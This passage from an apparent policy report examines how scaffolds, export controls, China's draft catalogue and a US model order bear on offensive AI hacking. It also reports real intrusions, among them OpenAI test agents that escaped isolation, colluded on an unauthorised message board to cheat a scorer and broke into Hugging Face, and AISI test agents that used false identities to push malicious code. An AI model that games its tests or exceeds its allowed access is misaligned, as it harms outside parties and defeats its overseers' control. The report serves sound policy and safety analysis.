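As models improve, then, a scaffold probably matters less for a task of fixed difficulty. On tasks at the limit of a model's ability, a good scaffold may still turn failure into occasional success, as the browser flaws found with AgentFlow suggest. Scaffolds also affect token use more reliably than success. *Finding the Right Fit* cites up to 40-fold differences in the tokens used per solved task, with only small changes in the pass rate. For an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets, using fewer tokens could matter as much as a few points of accuracy.

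A restriction would most limit people who run small models on their own hardware, but they are also the people a government would find hardest to monitor.

### Expertise and copying

Riegler and colleagues consider an objection that supports restricting models. The objection is that building an effective scaffold takes expertise, so an ordinary attacker who can't get a leading model can do very little. The researchers concede much of this. Their nine-out-of-nine result took months of design, knowledge of how different flaws arise, and the discipline to catch the version that was reading the answers. Without those, the small model was nearly useless.

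They reply that policy on offensive AI is mainly about state-aligned groups and organised criminals, who can build their own scaffolds, and that everyone else can copy a scaffold once somebody publishes it. AgentFlow's browser search, for example, ran on 192 processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. At the hourly price in Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning study, this would cost around $145,000. An intelligence agency or a large criminal group could easily afford that. A lone attacker probably couldn't, but could copy the finished scaffold for free.

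Cloudflare's guide explains how to organise the search for flaws across a whole company's code, and daedalus's *AI Vulnerability Research Harness* is already copying that method in an installable package. Such a package provides a plan and some working parts, but it doesn't guarantee Cloudflare's results, since a scaffold may need to be carefully connected to its target and may suit one model better than another.

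Automation could also reduce the need for expertise. *MetaVul* (2026) has AI agents generate scaffolds for detecting vulnerabilities, keeps the ones that best balance two measures of accuracy, and tests them on unseen code and with other models. The agents do the kind of trial and error that took Riegler and colleagues months.

Restricting publication would also hurt defenders, who have built most of the scaffolds described here. sysdesign-wiki's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's system has produced 7,245 findings for its engineers to act on. In *OpenHack* (2026), the security company Hadrian describes using an off-the-shelf language model, a few instructions and a scaffold to find, within hours, hundreds of issues in a dozen open-source applications used by the Dutch government. Hadrian then offered its method to other defenders. Scaffolds that work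 with cheap models may especially benefit small organisations. Vaughan (2026), in *Revelio and the Harness-First Thesis*, reports that one such system found flaws that eight years of automated testing had missed, at about $42 per project and with no false alarms.

Riegler and colleagues faced this choice with their own framework. They considered vetting the people who asked for it, but decided to release it openly because vetting would be hardest for small defenders and regulators to pass and would barely hinder well-funded attackers. They withheld only the harmful text that their jailbreak experiments had produced. Their reasoning is persuasive for a scaffold that works with a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a toy program, but weaker for one that finds new browser flaws, because even a few months' delay would let the browser's maker fix them first.

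A licensing rule like those in export controls on hacking tools could cause such a delay if it covered the sale or publication of the most capable attack-specific scaffolds. It would not affect a scaffold that a capable group builds and keeps private.

### Why the law has no clear place for the builder

European law already tends to assign responsibility to whoever controls a product. Riegler and colleagues give three examples. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, or repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, takes on the provider's duties. The Cyber Resilience Act makes a manufacturer responsible for the security of its finished product, including any open-source components. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer.

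By that principle, the person who assembles an offensive scaffold should be responsible for what it can do. In the nine-flaw experiment, the model alone could trigger none of the flaws, but the system that person built around it found all nine. Yet the AI Act's rules fit this person badly, and not only because the Act has no name for the role.

A provider's duties begin when it puts a system on the market or into service, and an in-house builder may do neither. The rule on substantial modification applies only to existing high-risk systems, and an open-weight language model may not be one. The duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's developer, and those that reach downstream companies are light and mostly concern information.

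The product laws leave a gap too. The Cyber Resilience Act covers whether a product is itself secure, so a scaffold could fully meet that standard and still be very good at breaking into other products. Someone who sells a scaffold is at least a manufacturer whom a regulator can find, but either law is much harder to apply to someone who posts the same code for free or runs it privately.

Riegler and colleagues leave it to regulators to decide who should pay when a scaffold causes harm, and they don't propose a new form of liability. They want builders and testers to state in their assessments how much of a system's skill comes from the model. They also want model developers to present their own test results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, together with the test conditions. AISI similarly asks evaluators to disclose their token, time and cost limits. Such reporting would have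 made the Terminal-Bench scores much easier to interpret, and security companies that already publish their results could easily comply.

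## The record of export controls on hacking tools

A licensing rule for attack-specific scaffolds would have a precedent in export controls. Since 2013, dozens of governments have agreed to require permission before anyone exports certain hacking tools, and security researchers have argued for much of that time about what the rules cover. Export controls are narrower than a ban because they apply only when a tool or the knowledge behind it goes abroad or reaches a foreigner, so people can still build and use the same tool at home.

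### What the 2013 entries cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 member states, including the US, most of Europe and Russia, but not China or Israel. Its members agree on control lists by consensus, and each enforces them through its own law. The members added entries on hacking tools in December 2013, after researchers found governments using commercial European spyware against activists.

The entries depend on the definition of intrusion software. To qualify, software must evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, and it must also either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal course so that it runs instructions from outside. The malformed picture would not qualify because it only crashed the photo service, but a later version that got past the server's memory protections and ran an attacker's commands would.

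The lists control the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. Another entry covers "technology" for developing it, which in export law means know-how. Someone could therefore send intrusion software abroad without a licence under the software entry, but would need one for a program that generates it, sends it to targets, or controls the machines it breaks into. Without this exclusion, anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop would be exporting a controlled item.

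It also means that the 2013 wording fits offensive scaffolds surprisingly well for a text that predates them. A scaffold that has a model write exploits and then launches them is software for generating and delivering intrusion software.

Two general features of the lists narrow the entries a lot. A tool has to be "specially designed or modified" for the controlled function, so an ordinary text editor isn't covered just because somebody wrote an exploit in it. The lists also exempt software and technology in the public domain, meaning anything available without restrictions on sharing it.

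### The objections and the failed US proposal

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the entries into effect. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused licences for tools that included or supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

The department received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Many researchers objected to the definition, which was based on what software does and so couldn't distinguish security products and research tools from attack tools. Security products often change how a running program behaves, and a researcher who wants to prove that a flaw is serious may have to get past the same protections as an attacker.

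The control on technology caused even more trouble. A good report of a flaw explains how to exploit it, so a researcher might have needed a licence to send one to a foreign software company. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country also counts as an export, so a researcher might have needed a licence to discuss a bug with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Anyone responding to a live attack on computers in several countries would have had no time to wait for a licence.

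In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan because of the legal difficulty of moving the results across borders. Researchers at the contest demonstrate exploits so that manufacturers can fix the flaws. Japan had already adopted the 2013 entries, so the withdrawal happened under rules in force, not under the American draft.

The Commerce Department never put its proposal into effect. In 2016 the US government went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the entries.

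### The 2017 exemptions and the 2021 US rule

In December 2017, the members agreed to replace "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it by the narrower term "command and control", so that a program would no longer be covered merely for exchanging data with intrusion software. They also exempted tools that only deliver software updates and do so with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.

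The most important changes were to the controls on technology, which no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating a fix, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. Both exemptions depend on who receives the information and why, so the same explanation of a flaw may be exempt when a researcher sends it to the software's maker but controlled when the researcher sells it to a foreign broker.

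The exemptions cover know-how but not items under the software entry. A scaffold that writes and launches exploits isn't exempt just because its maker hopes customers will use it to repair their systems.

In October 2021, the US published a new rule, which took effect in March 2022. It requires a licence for the controlled items, but a broad exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets companies sell to most customers in most countries without applying for one. The exception is narrower for government customers in a long list of countries, including China and Russia, and for most private customers in those two. Exporters also can't use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

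The 2015 proposal would have required government approval for nearly every sale. The 2021 rule mostly leaves exporters to check their own customers, which is much easier for defenders but works only if there is a seller who knows the buyer.

### Three cases

#### An AI penetration-testing scaffold

Suppose a security company sells a scaffold that uses a general-purpose model to test clients' networks. The scaffold has the model look for a flaw and write an exploit that gets past the network's protections, then sends the exploit and controls the compromised machine. The software entry would almost certainly cover the scaffold. Under the American exception, the company could sell it without a licence to a bank in Brazil, but not to a Chinese government agency.

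A scaffold that stops once it has found a flaw and caused a crash would probably fall outside the entry, because it doesn't generate intrusion software. A company could therefore sell the flaw-finder without a licence and the exploit-writing part as a separate, licensed product. That would be reasonable if customers could get the exploit-writing part only from the company. But a general-purpose model may be able to write the exploit from the crash, and then separating the products would achieve little.

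The model inside the scaffold is harder to classify. The US test is whether an item's properties are "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function, and a model trained for many tasks would probably not meet it. A model fine-tuned to write exploits might, but a regulator would first have to decide whether the software entry covers a file of weights. When the US tried to control the weights of leading models in January 2025, it created a new entry for them, which it rescinded that May.

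#### A general coding agent with a scanner attached

The photo company's coding agent can edit files, run commands and call a vulnerability scanner. None of this is specially designed to generate or deliver intrusion software, so the entries shouldn't apply, even if the model can write an exploit when asked.

If a user then connects a tool that launches exploits, that tool may be a controlled item. The combined system may be one too, since the entry also covers software "modified" for the purpose. But the user needs a licence only to export them. An attacker who assembles the system in one country and uses it from there against a hospital in another may break several hacking laws, but export licensing is unlikely to stop them because they never transfer it to anyone.

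#### A public repository

If the security company posts its scaffold online for anyone to download, the public-domain exemption frees it from the controls. The Metasploit Framework, an open-source collection of exploits and tools for launching them, has circulated this way for many years. The exemption helps defenders, who can inspect, improve and share such tools without legal advice, but attackers can copy them just as freely.

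The exemption depends on who can access the code, not on who owns the repository. A private repository shared with selected foreign partners isn't public, so a controlled scaffold stored there could still need a licence. The exemption therefore gives a company that finds licensing burdensome a strange incentive to release the tool to everyone, including the people the rule is meant to stop.

A government could remove the exemption for the most capable attack-specific scaffolds. It would then have to stop people from publishing code, which would raise free-speech objections in some countries and not affect copies already online.

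### What licensing has achieved

Governments have mostly used these controls on companies that sell spyware to other governments. In 2016, after leaked emails exposed the customers of the Italian company Hacking Team, Italy withdrew the company's global export licence. The company then had to ask permission for each sale outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. By then the group had become insolvent.

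Export licensing leaves the decision to a government, which may approve the sale. Israel follows the Wassenaar lists, though it is not a member. Its defence ministry licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus, which some customers used to spy on journalists and activists. The EU responded to such problems in its 2021 regulation, which can require a licence even for unlisted surveillance tools if the exporter knows they may be used for repression.

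These cases show that licensing can affect a company with an office, a bank account and named customers. They don't show how many harmful sales licensing prevented, because refused applications and abandoned deals rarely become public. There is also no good comparison between similar countries with and without the controls.

Licensing scaffolds is therefore most likely to work when a company sells an unusually capable one to foreign customers. The evidence gives little reason to expect the same effect on criminals who write their own, and it does not cover a military unit that builds a scaffold for its own use.

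### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the wider market in commercial intrusion tools. It covers software and services, including those of companies that break into systems for a client without handing over a tool. More than 20 governments supported its opening declaration, along with companies and civil-society groups, but China, Russia and Israel did not.

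The declaration sets out four principles: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. In April 2025 supporters added a code of practice for states, which covers how they regulate the market and how they buy and use intrusion tools themselves. The guidance on buying and use fills a gap in export controls, since a government that licenses its own companies' sales can still be careless in buying and using tools from other suppliers.

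A code of this kind could cover offensive scaffolds even without an agreed technical definition of them. For example, a government could refuse to buy from a company that sells to abusive customers, whether the product is spyware or an AI agent. But the code is voluntary, and it works by changing how money moves through a market, which free scaffolds don't depend on.

### China's draft catalogue

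China has proposed export controls that explicitly cover AI hacking technologies. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue in Announcement No. 48. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026).

The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted technologies, which need an export licence, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), an English translation of the previous version. The law firm JT&N counts six prohibited and 17 restricted AI entries in its guide to the draft, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

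MOFCOM named the two main hacking entries in its answers to reporters, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduced in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Exporting 人工智能驱动的恶意代码生成与变异技术 ("AI-driven malicious-code generation and mutation technology") would be prohibited, and exporting 人工智能辅助漏洞挖掘技术 ("AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology") would need a licence. The conditions in the table come from *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an English summary by the law firm Akin.

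| Technology | Proposed treatment | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven generation of malicious code, adaptive evasion, and automatic changes to avoid detection | Prohibited | Meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| High-performance AI agents | Prohibited | Used in highly sensitive settings such as those same systems |
| AI-assisted vulnerability discovery | Licence | Meets set benchmarks |
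| Agent technology for planning, working with other agents, using tools, and game-theoretic decisions | Licence | Meets set thresholds |
| Weights, source code and architecture of large models | Licence | At least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking in certain capabilities |

The draft treats generating attacks more strictly than finding flaws. This makes sense given the evidence from Claude Opus 5 that flaw-finding comes with general coding ability and exploit writing is easier to hold back. JT&N notes that the drafters chose to require a licence for vulnerability discovery, which has both defensive and offensive uses. That requirement still goes further than the Wassenaar entries, which don't cover a tool that only finds flaws. Depending on the benchmarks, a good coding model might need a licence because of a skill it acquired while learning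 to program.

The condition about attacking critical infrastructure probably does little to narrow the ban on malicious code. Hospitals, power companies and government offices use much of the same software as everyone else, so a tool that can write exploits for common systems can usually threaten these organizations too. Most of the narrowing would have to come from the technical thresholds.

The prohibited agent entry covers agents used in China's sensitive systems, whatever their hacking ability, presumably to keep knowledge of those systems from going abroad. The licensed agent entry covers general agent skills. JT&N says the draft considers how deeply an agent can carry out a task, how accurate and successful it is, and how well it can operate a computer, so agent features alone don't make a product restricted.

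In the earlier cases, the draft would probably prohibit exporting a strong penetration-testing scaffold that writes exploits, but it might not prohibit exporting a weaker one. The coding agent with a scanner might need a licence under either the vulnerability entry or the agent entry. A scaffold already in a public repository would be exempt, as it is under Wassenaar.

### Publication and remote access

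MOFCOM's exemption covers AI technology that is already public through open-source release, academic papers or other means. For new open-source releases of restricted technologies, the ministry proposes automatic licences, which would let the export go ahead almost as soon as the developer reports it. Akin describes these licences as applying only to restricted technologies, so posting a new prohibited tool online would presumably break the rule, even though tools of the same kind that are already public are exempt.

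That could delay the spread of new attack tools if Chinese developers obeyed it. But the exemption also gives companies a reason to publish before the final catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, makes this point about large models.

The draft doesn't name GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.AI made available in August, and the public-domain exemption would seem to protect the weights already online. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview 410 times each on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 completed the full exploit 50 times (12%) and Mythos Preview 56 times (14%), a difference that could be due to chance. On this test, at least, a model that anyone can download was about as good as the one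 Anthropic had kept from general release in April.

Remote access is a larger exception. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers would count as a transfer, but giving the customer access through an app, a website or a programming interface would not. A company that runs such a model on its own cloud abroad might get an automatic licence. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), Reuters reported that researchers at major Chinese laboratories were asking whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad.

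The control exempts remote use, even though an attacker may need only the exploit that a hosted model writes. The provider does keep control of a hosted model, whereas it loses control once it hands over the weights. The exemption also makes commercial sense. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that the approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

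### Interim registration and the draft's status

China did not wait for the final catalogue before collecting information. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including under deals that had begun but weren't complete. MOFCOM lists three kinds of export that need registration, and can add others:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad;
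- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad;
- putting the technology's owner or controller under foreign control.

The company must report the technology's sender, recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. It must also decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and suggests the government wants better data before deciding what to license.

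Such a register could show officials which companies sell AI hacking tools and to whom, which few governments know. It would reveal less about free releases. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to open-sourcing or to sharing code within a corporate group, but someone who posts a scaffold anonymously is unlikely to fill in the form.

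The rules on prohibition and licensing were still a draft in late November, so there is no evidence yet about whether the prohibitions work. Public comments closed on 15 November. JT&N still described the catalogue as under consultation on 17 November, and Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of both the controls and the registration duty remained unsettled.

It is unclear whether China's draft export controls are mainly meant to prevent cyberattacks. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the ministry's spokesperson as saying that malicious-code technology could threaten humanity's shared security if non-state actors obtained it. ChinaTalk accepts that the hacking entries are chiefly about state security, but it sees the entries on leading models and chips as protecting intellectual property. The catalogue also has a political history. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export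 curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China added algorithms to it in 2020, after the US threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

China's ban would also cover only exports. It wouldn't prevent a Chinese company from selling an exploit-writing scaffold to the Chinese government, or a government agency from building one. The same is true of the Wassenaar rules and their members, which is probably one reason states have been willing to accept such controls.

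### A US order against whole models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two entire models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which was a much blunter approach than listing hacking tools. The order reportedly followed the code-repair jailbreak that Anthropic described in its statement. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

The order covered remote use, which rules on exporting tools tend to leave out. Foreign customers used these models without receiving the weights, and US officials have generally treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export. China's draft makes a similar distinction. Anthropic could carry out the order because it controlled access to the models, but a government imposing the same restriction on GLM-5.3 would have to find copies on other people's computers.

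Stopping all use also avoided the problem of defining an offensive scaffold. But the order applied to everything the models did, from translation to repairing software, and it classified people by nationality rather than purpose. A foreign hospital's security team would lose access along with foreign criminals, while an American criminal could keep it. These drawbacks were especially hard to justify for Fable 5, whose safeguards already passed cyber requests to a weaker model, unless the government believed the reported bypass had made those safeguards ineffective.

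It is hard to say whether the order prevented any attacks. It lasted less than a month, and a drop in attacks over such a short time could have many causes. Attackers could also have switched to other models, although those might have been worse at writing exploits.

A narrower order might have suspended only the tools that let the models launch exploits against outside systems. But the reported bypass was a request to repair code, so the user may not have needed any attack tools.

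## Incident reports: AI agents in real intrusions

Reports of real intrusions show which models and tools attackers have used. Five cases since 2025 are documented in enough detail to consider which of the four restrictions would have applied. In three, people set out to break into other organisations. In the other two, researchers were testing models when the agents attacked outsiders without being told to.

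### A coding assistant used for espionage

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

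The group built its own scaffold around Claude, a general-purpose model. The scaffold divided each attack into small technical jobs, assigned them to several copies of the model and tracked the results. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source penetration-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that independent analysts found this toolkit unsophisticated and thought the novelty lay in the coordination and volume of work.

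Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. The share depends on what one counts. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit, breaking in and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The human share of the time in that example was 3–4%. But people also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. They had to check Claude's claims too, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

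Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days, but by then the group had already broken into some networks.

### Attacks with a free scaffold

A year later, attackers no longer had to build a scaffold. ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing scaffold developed in China, works with any model the user connects. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found a China-linked espionage group, Vapor Panda, using ARTEX from 17 October 2026. Over 11 days, a single ARTEX controller directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence companies. The controller ran mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

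The number of successful attacks is less clear. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations in its report. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company told another news site the group had compromised about 140 organisations, including break-ins in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence.

A CrowdStrike executive said that hackers typing commands by hand usually manage up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. This was Vapor Panda's first observed use of AI in its intrusions, and the group attacked industries it hadn't been known to target before, such as pharmaceuticals and semiconductors. The change in targets is a rough sign of uplift, though the group may have had other reasons for it.

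The techniques were familiar. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a stolen file from 2022 containing keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. CrowdStrike's account has some outside support from Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*, which reports that the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority blamed a known Chinese hacking group for an attack on the foreign ministry. CrowdStrike didn't name its Greek victim, so it is unclear whether the two accounts concern the same break-in.

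A person still directed the campaign, giving the agents instructions in Chinese at decision points. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a Google threat researcher had not yet seen evidence of hacking without any human involvement.

A lone criminal may have used the same scaffold a few weeks earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike traced a series of data thefts from South Korean financial firms to an ARTEX user. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that this user was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. ARTEX ran on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and the attacker also ran Claude Code sessions with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Two banks reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people.

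ARTEX also shows that a developer can do little to stop misuse of a scaffold after releasing it. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the developer took the original code offline on 8 October because of the abuse. Vapor Panda started using ARTEX nine days later. Copies and a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, were still spreading, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

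Attackers have also used another open-source scaffold, CyberStrikeAI. The security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which the attackers broke in manually and the agent then took three to four days to gain control of administrator accounts.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own agents. They had been taking ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test, in an environment that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from the internet.

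GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but an unreleased research model of about the same size did most of the damage. OpenAI says it trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other abilities. The agents had a command line, a browser and a package installer, much like ordinary coding agents. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

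OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this to tasks that the agents couldn't solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they spent six days on the company's premises. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their recorded reasoning shows that they most often did so to learn how the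 test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The attack didn't improve their scores, because most agents already had the answer they needed and the scorer didn't make the extra check that worried them.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to calling these models "rogue", because the word shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They say the models did what they were told, and nobody had reliably enforced any limits. Their point about responsibility is fair, but clearer instructions might not have been enough. In the records OpenAI published, one agent noted that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, then put solving its task first.

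The behaviour began before the hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, an agent working on a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files and tried to break into an internal service to get internet access. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The training reinforced it, which may have encouraged the model to do the same in its hacking tests. A ban on offensive training environments wouldn't have covered the spreadsheet exercise.

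People had chances to intervene. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual network activity by agents being tested on ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

The incident also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, commercial models' safeguards couldn't distinguish Hugging Face's incident responders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to reconstruct about 17,600 recorded events, which also kept the stolen passwords in those records from leaving its systems. The FBI lists GLM among the models that attackers connect to ARTEX, so a rule against releasing such models would have affected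 both attackers and defenders.

### The UK's tests

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, AISI had a similar incident. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the institute was testing seven models with internet access and without their cyber-misuse filters. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), covers 122 attempts at two hacking challenges from 25 to 28 July. In 10 of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

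Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for some. Mythos 5 isn't necessarily more prone to such behaviour, since the number of actions also depends on how many runs each model had. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

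The AI Security Institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the activity had begun three days earlier, so the quick containment is weak evidence of how soon the institute could notice the problem.

The rate was about 8% (10 of 122 runs), but it doesn't apply to products on sale, because AISI had deliberately removed safeguards and allowed internet access. In September, AISI also reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

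Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes voluntary guidance from October 2026 in which US agencies treat "control incidents" as a separate category. The guidance defines a control incident as a significant action in which a highly capable agent breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without direction from an operator or an adversary. The three campaigns described earlier do not meet this definition because people directed them.

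### Matching the cases to the restrictions

| Incident | Model | Scaffold and tools | Human direction | Result | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude, general-purpose | Private scaffold around Claude Code; open-source tools | People chose targets and approved major steps | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins | Anthropic |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek, general-purpose; second model unknown | ARTEX | An operator gave instructions at decision points | Over 200 targets; nine break-ins confirmed, about 140 estimated | CrowdStrike |
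| South Korean financial firms | DeepSeek v4.1-flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, all general-purpose | ARTEX and Claude Code | Probably one person; degree of control unknown | At least two banks; total unknown | CrowdStrike |
| Hugging Face | Research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, general-purpose; extent of cyber training unknown | Test environment with ordinary coding tools | Nobody directed the attack | Code run on 41 servers, private data copied | OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research |
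| AISI tests | Mostly Mythos 5, general-purpose; extent of cyber training unknown | Internet access; scaffold unknown | Nobody directed the actions | 19 actions in 10 runs, no known harm | AISI |

The next table shows whether each restriction would have applied.

| Incident | Cyber-specialised fine-tunes | Offensive scaffolds | Exploit data and training environments | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
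| GTG-1002 | No | Not a rule on sale or publication | Probably little effect | Yes, through Anthropic's control of accounts |
| Vapor Panda | None known | Yes, but copies were already public | Probably little effect | Depends on who hosted the models, which is unknown |
| South Korean financial firms | None known | Yes for ARTEX, no for Claude Code | Unknown | Depends on who hosted the models, which is unknown |
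| Hugging Face | No | No | Possibly, because the agents wrote new exploits | Yes, if the rule covers internal tests |
| AISI tests | No | Unknown | Probably little effect on the most serious action | Yes, if the rule covers evaluators |

None of the five cases involved a known cyber-specialised fine-tune. Attackers may use such models without anyone noticing, but general-purpose models were good enough for these campaigns.

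Leaving exploit data out of training would probably have done little to stop the two espionage groups. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The Hugging Face agents found previously unknown flaws and wrote exploits for them. A model that was worse at writing exploits might not have escaped the test environment, so leaving out exploit data might have helped most in this incident, which had no human attacker.

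A rule on offensive scaffolds would target products like ARTEX, and stopping ARTEX's first release might have delayed these attacks. But GTG-1002 built its scaffold for its own use, and the OpenAI agents needed no special scaffold.

Deployment rules fit the most cases, but they include two different kinds of rule. Trusted access could have made it harder for GTG-1002 to get accounts with strong cyber functions. It would have less effect on someone running a downloaded DeepSeek model, and Ding and Anderson say hackers like open-weight models partly because they can run them locally. Neither Help Net Security nor iTnews reports whether Vapor Panda ran its model locally or used a hosted service. Even where a provider checks its customers, an attacker can use somebody else's account. Amazon's decoy systems recorded a campaign in which ARTEX agents stole access keys for AI models, then ran their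 search for more keys on the victims' accounts.

Trusted access would not have prevented the two test incidents, because OpenAI and AISI were authorised users. Such tests need better isolation and monitoring, and a person ready to stop them. Both organisations have since added controls. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus too much on the terms on which developers release models and too little on how people deploy them. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a rule that took effect at release would not have covered it.

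Requiring human approval might have stopped the agents under test, since somebody would have had to approve an attack on an outside company. But GTG-1002 already had people approving each major step, and Vapor Panda had an operator giving instructions, so both groups could have met a simple human-control rule while breaking into other people's networks. The rule would have to specify what the person is allowed to authorise, which is a central problem for rules on state operators.

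### What the reports leave out

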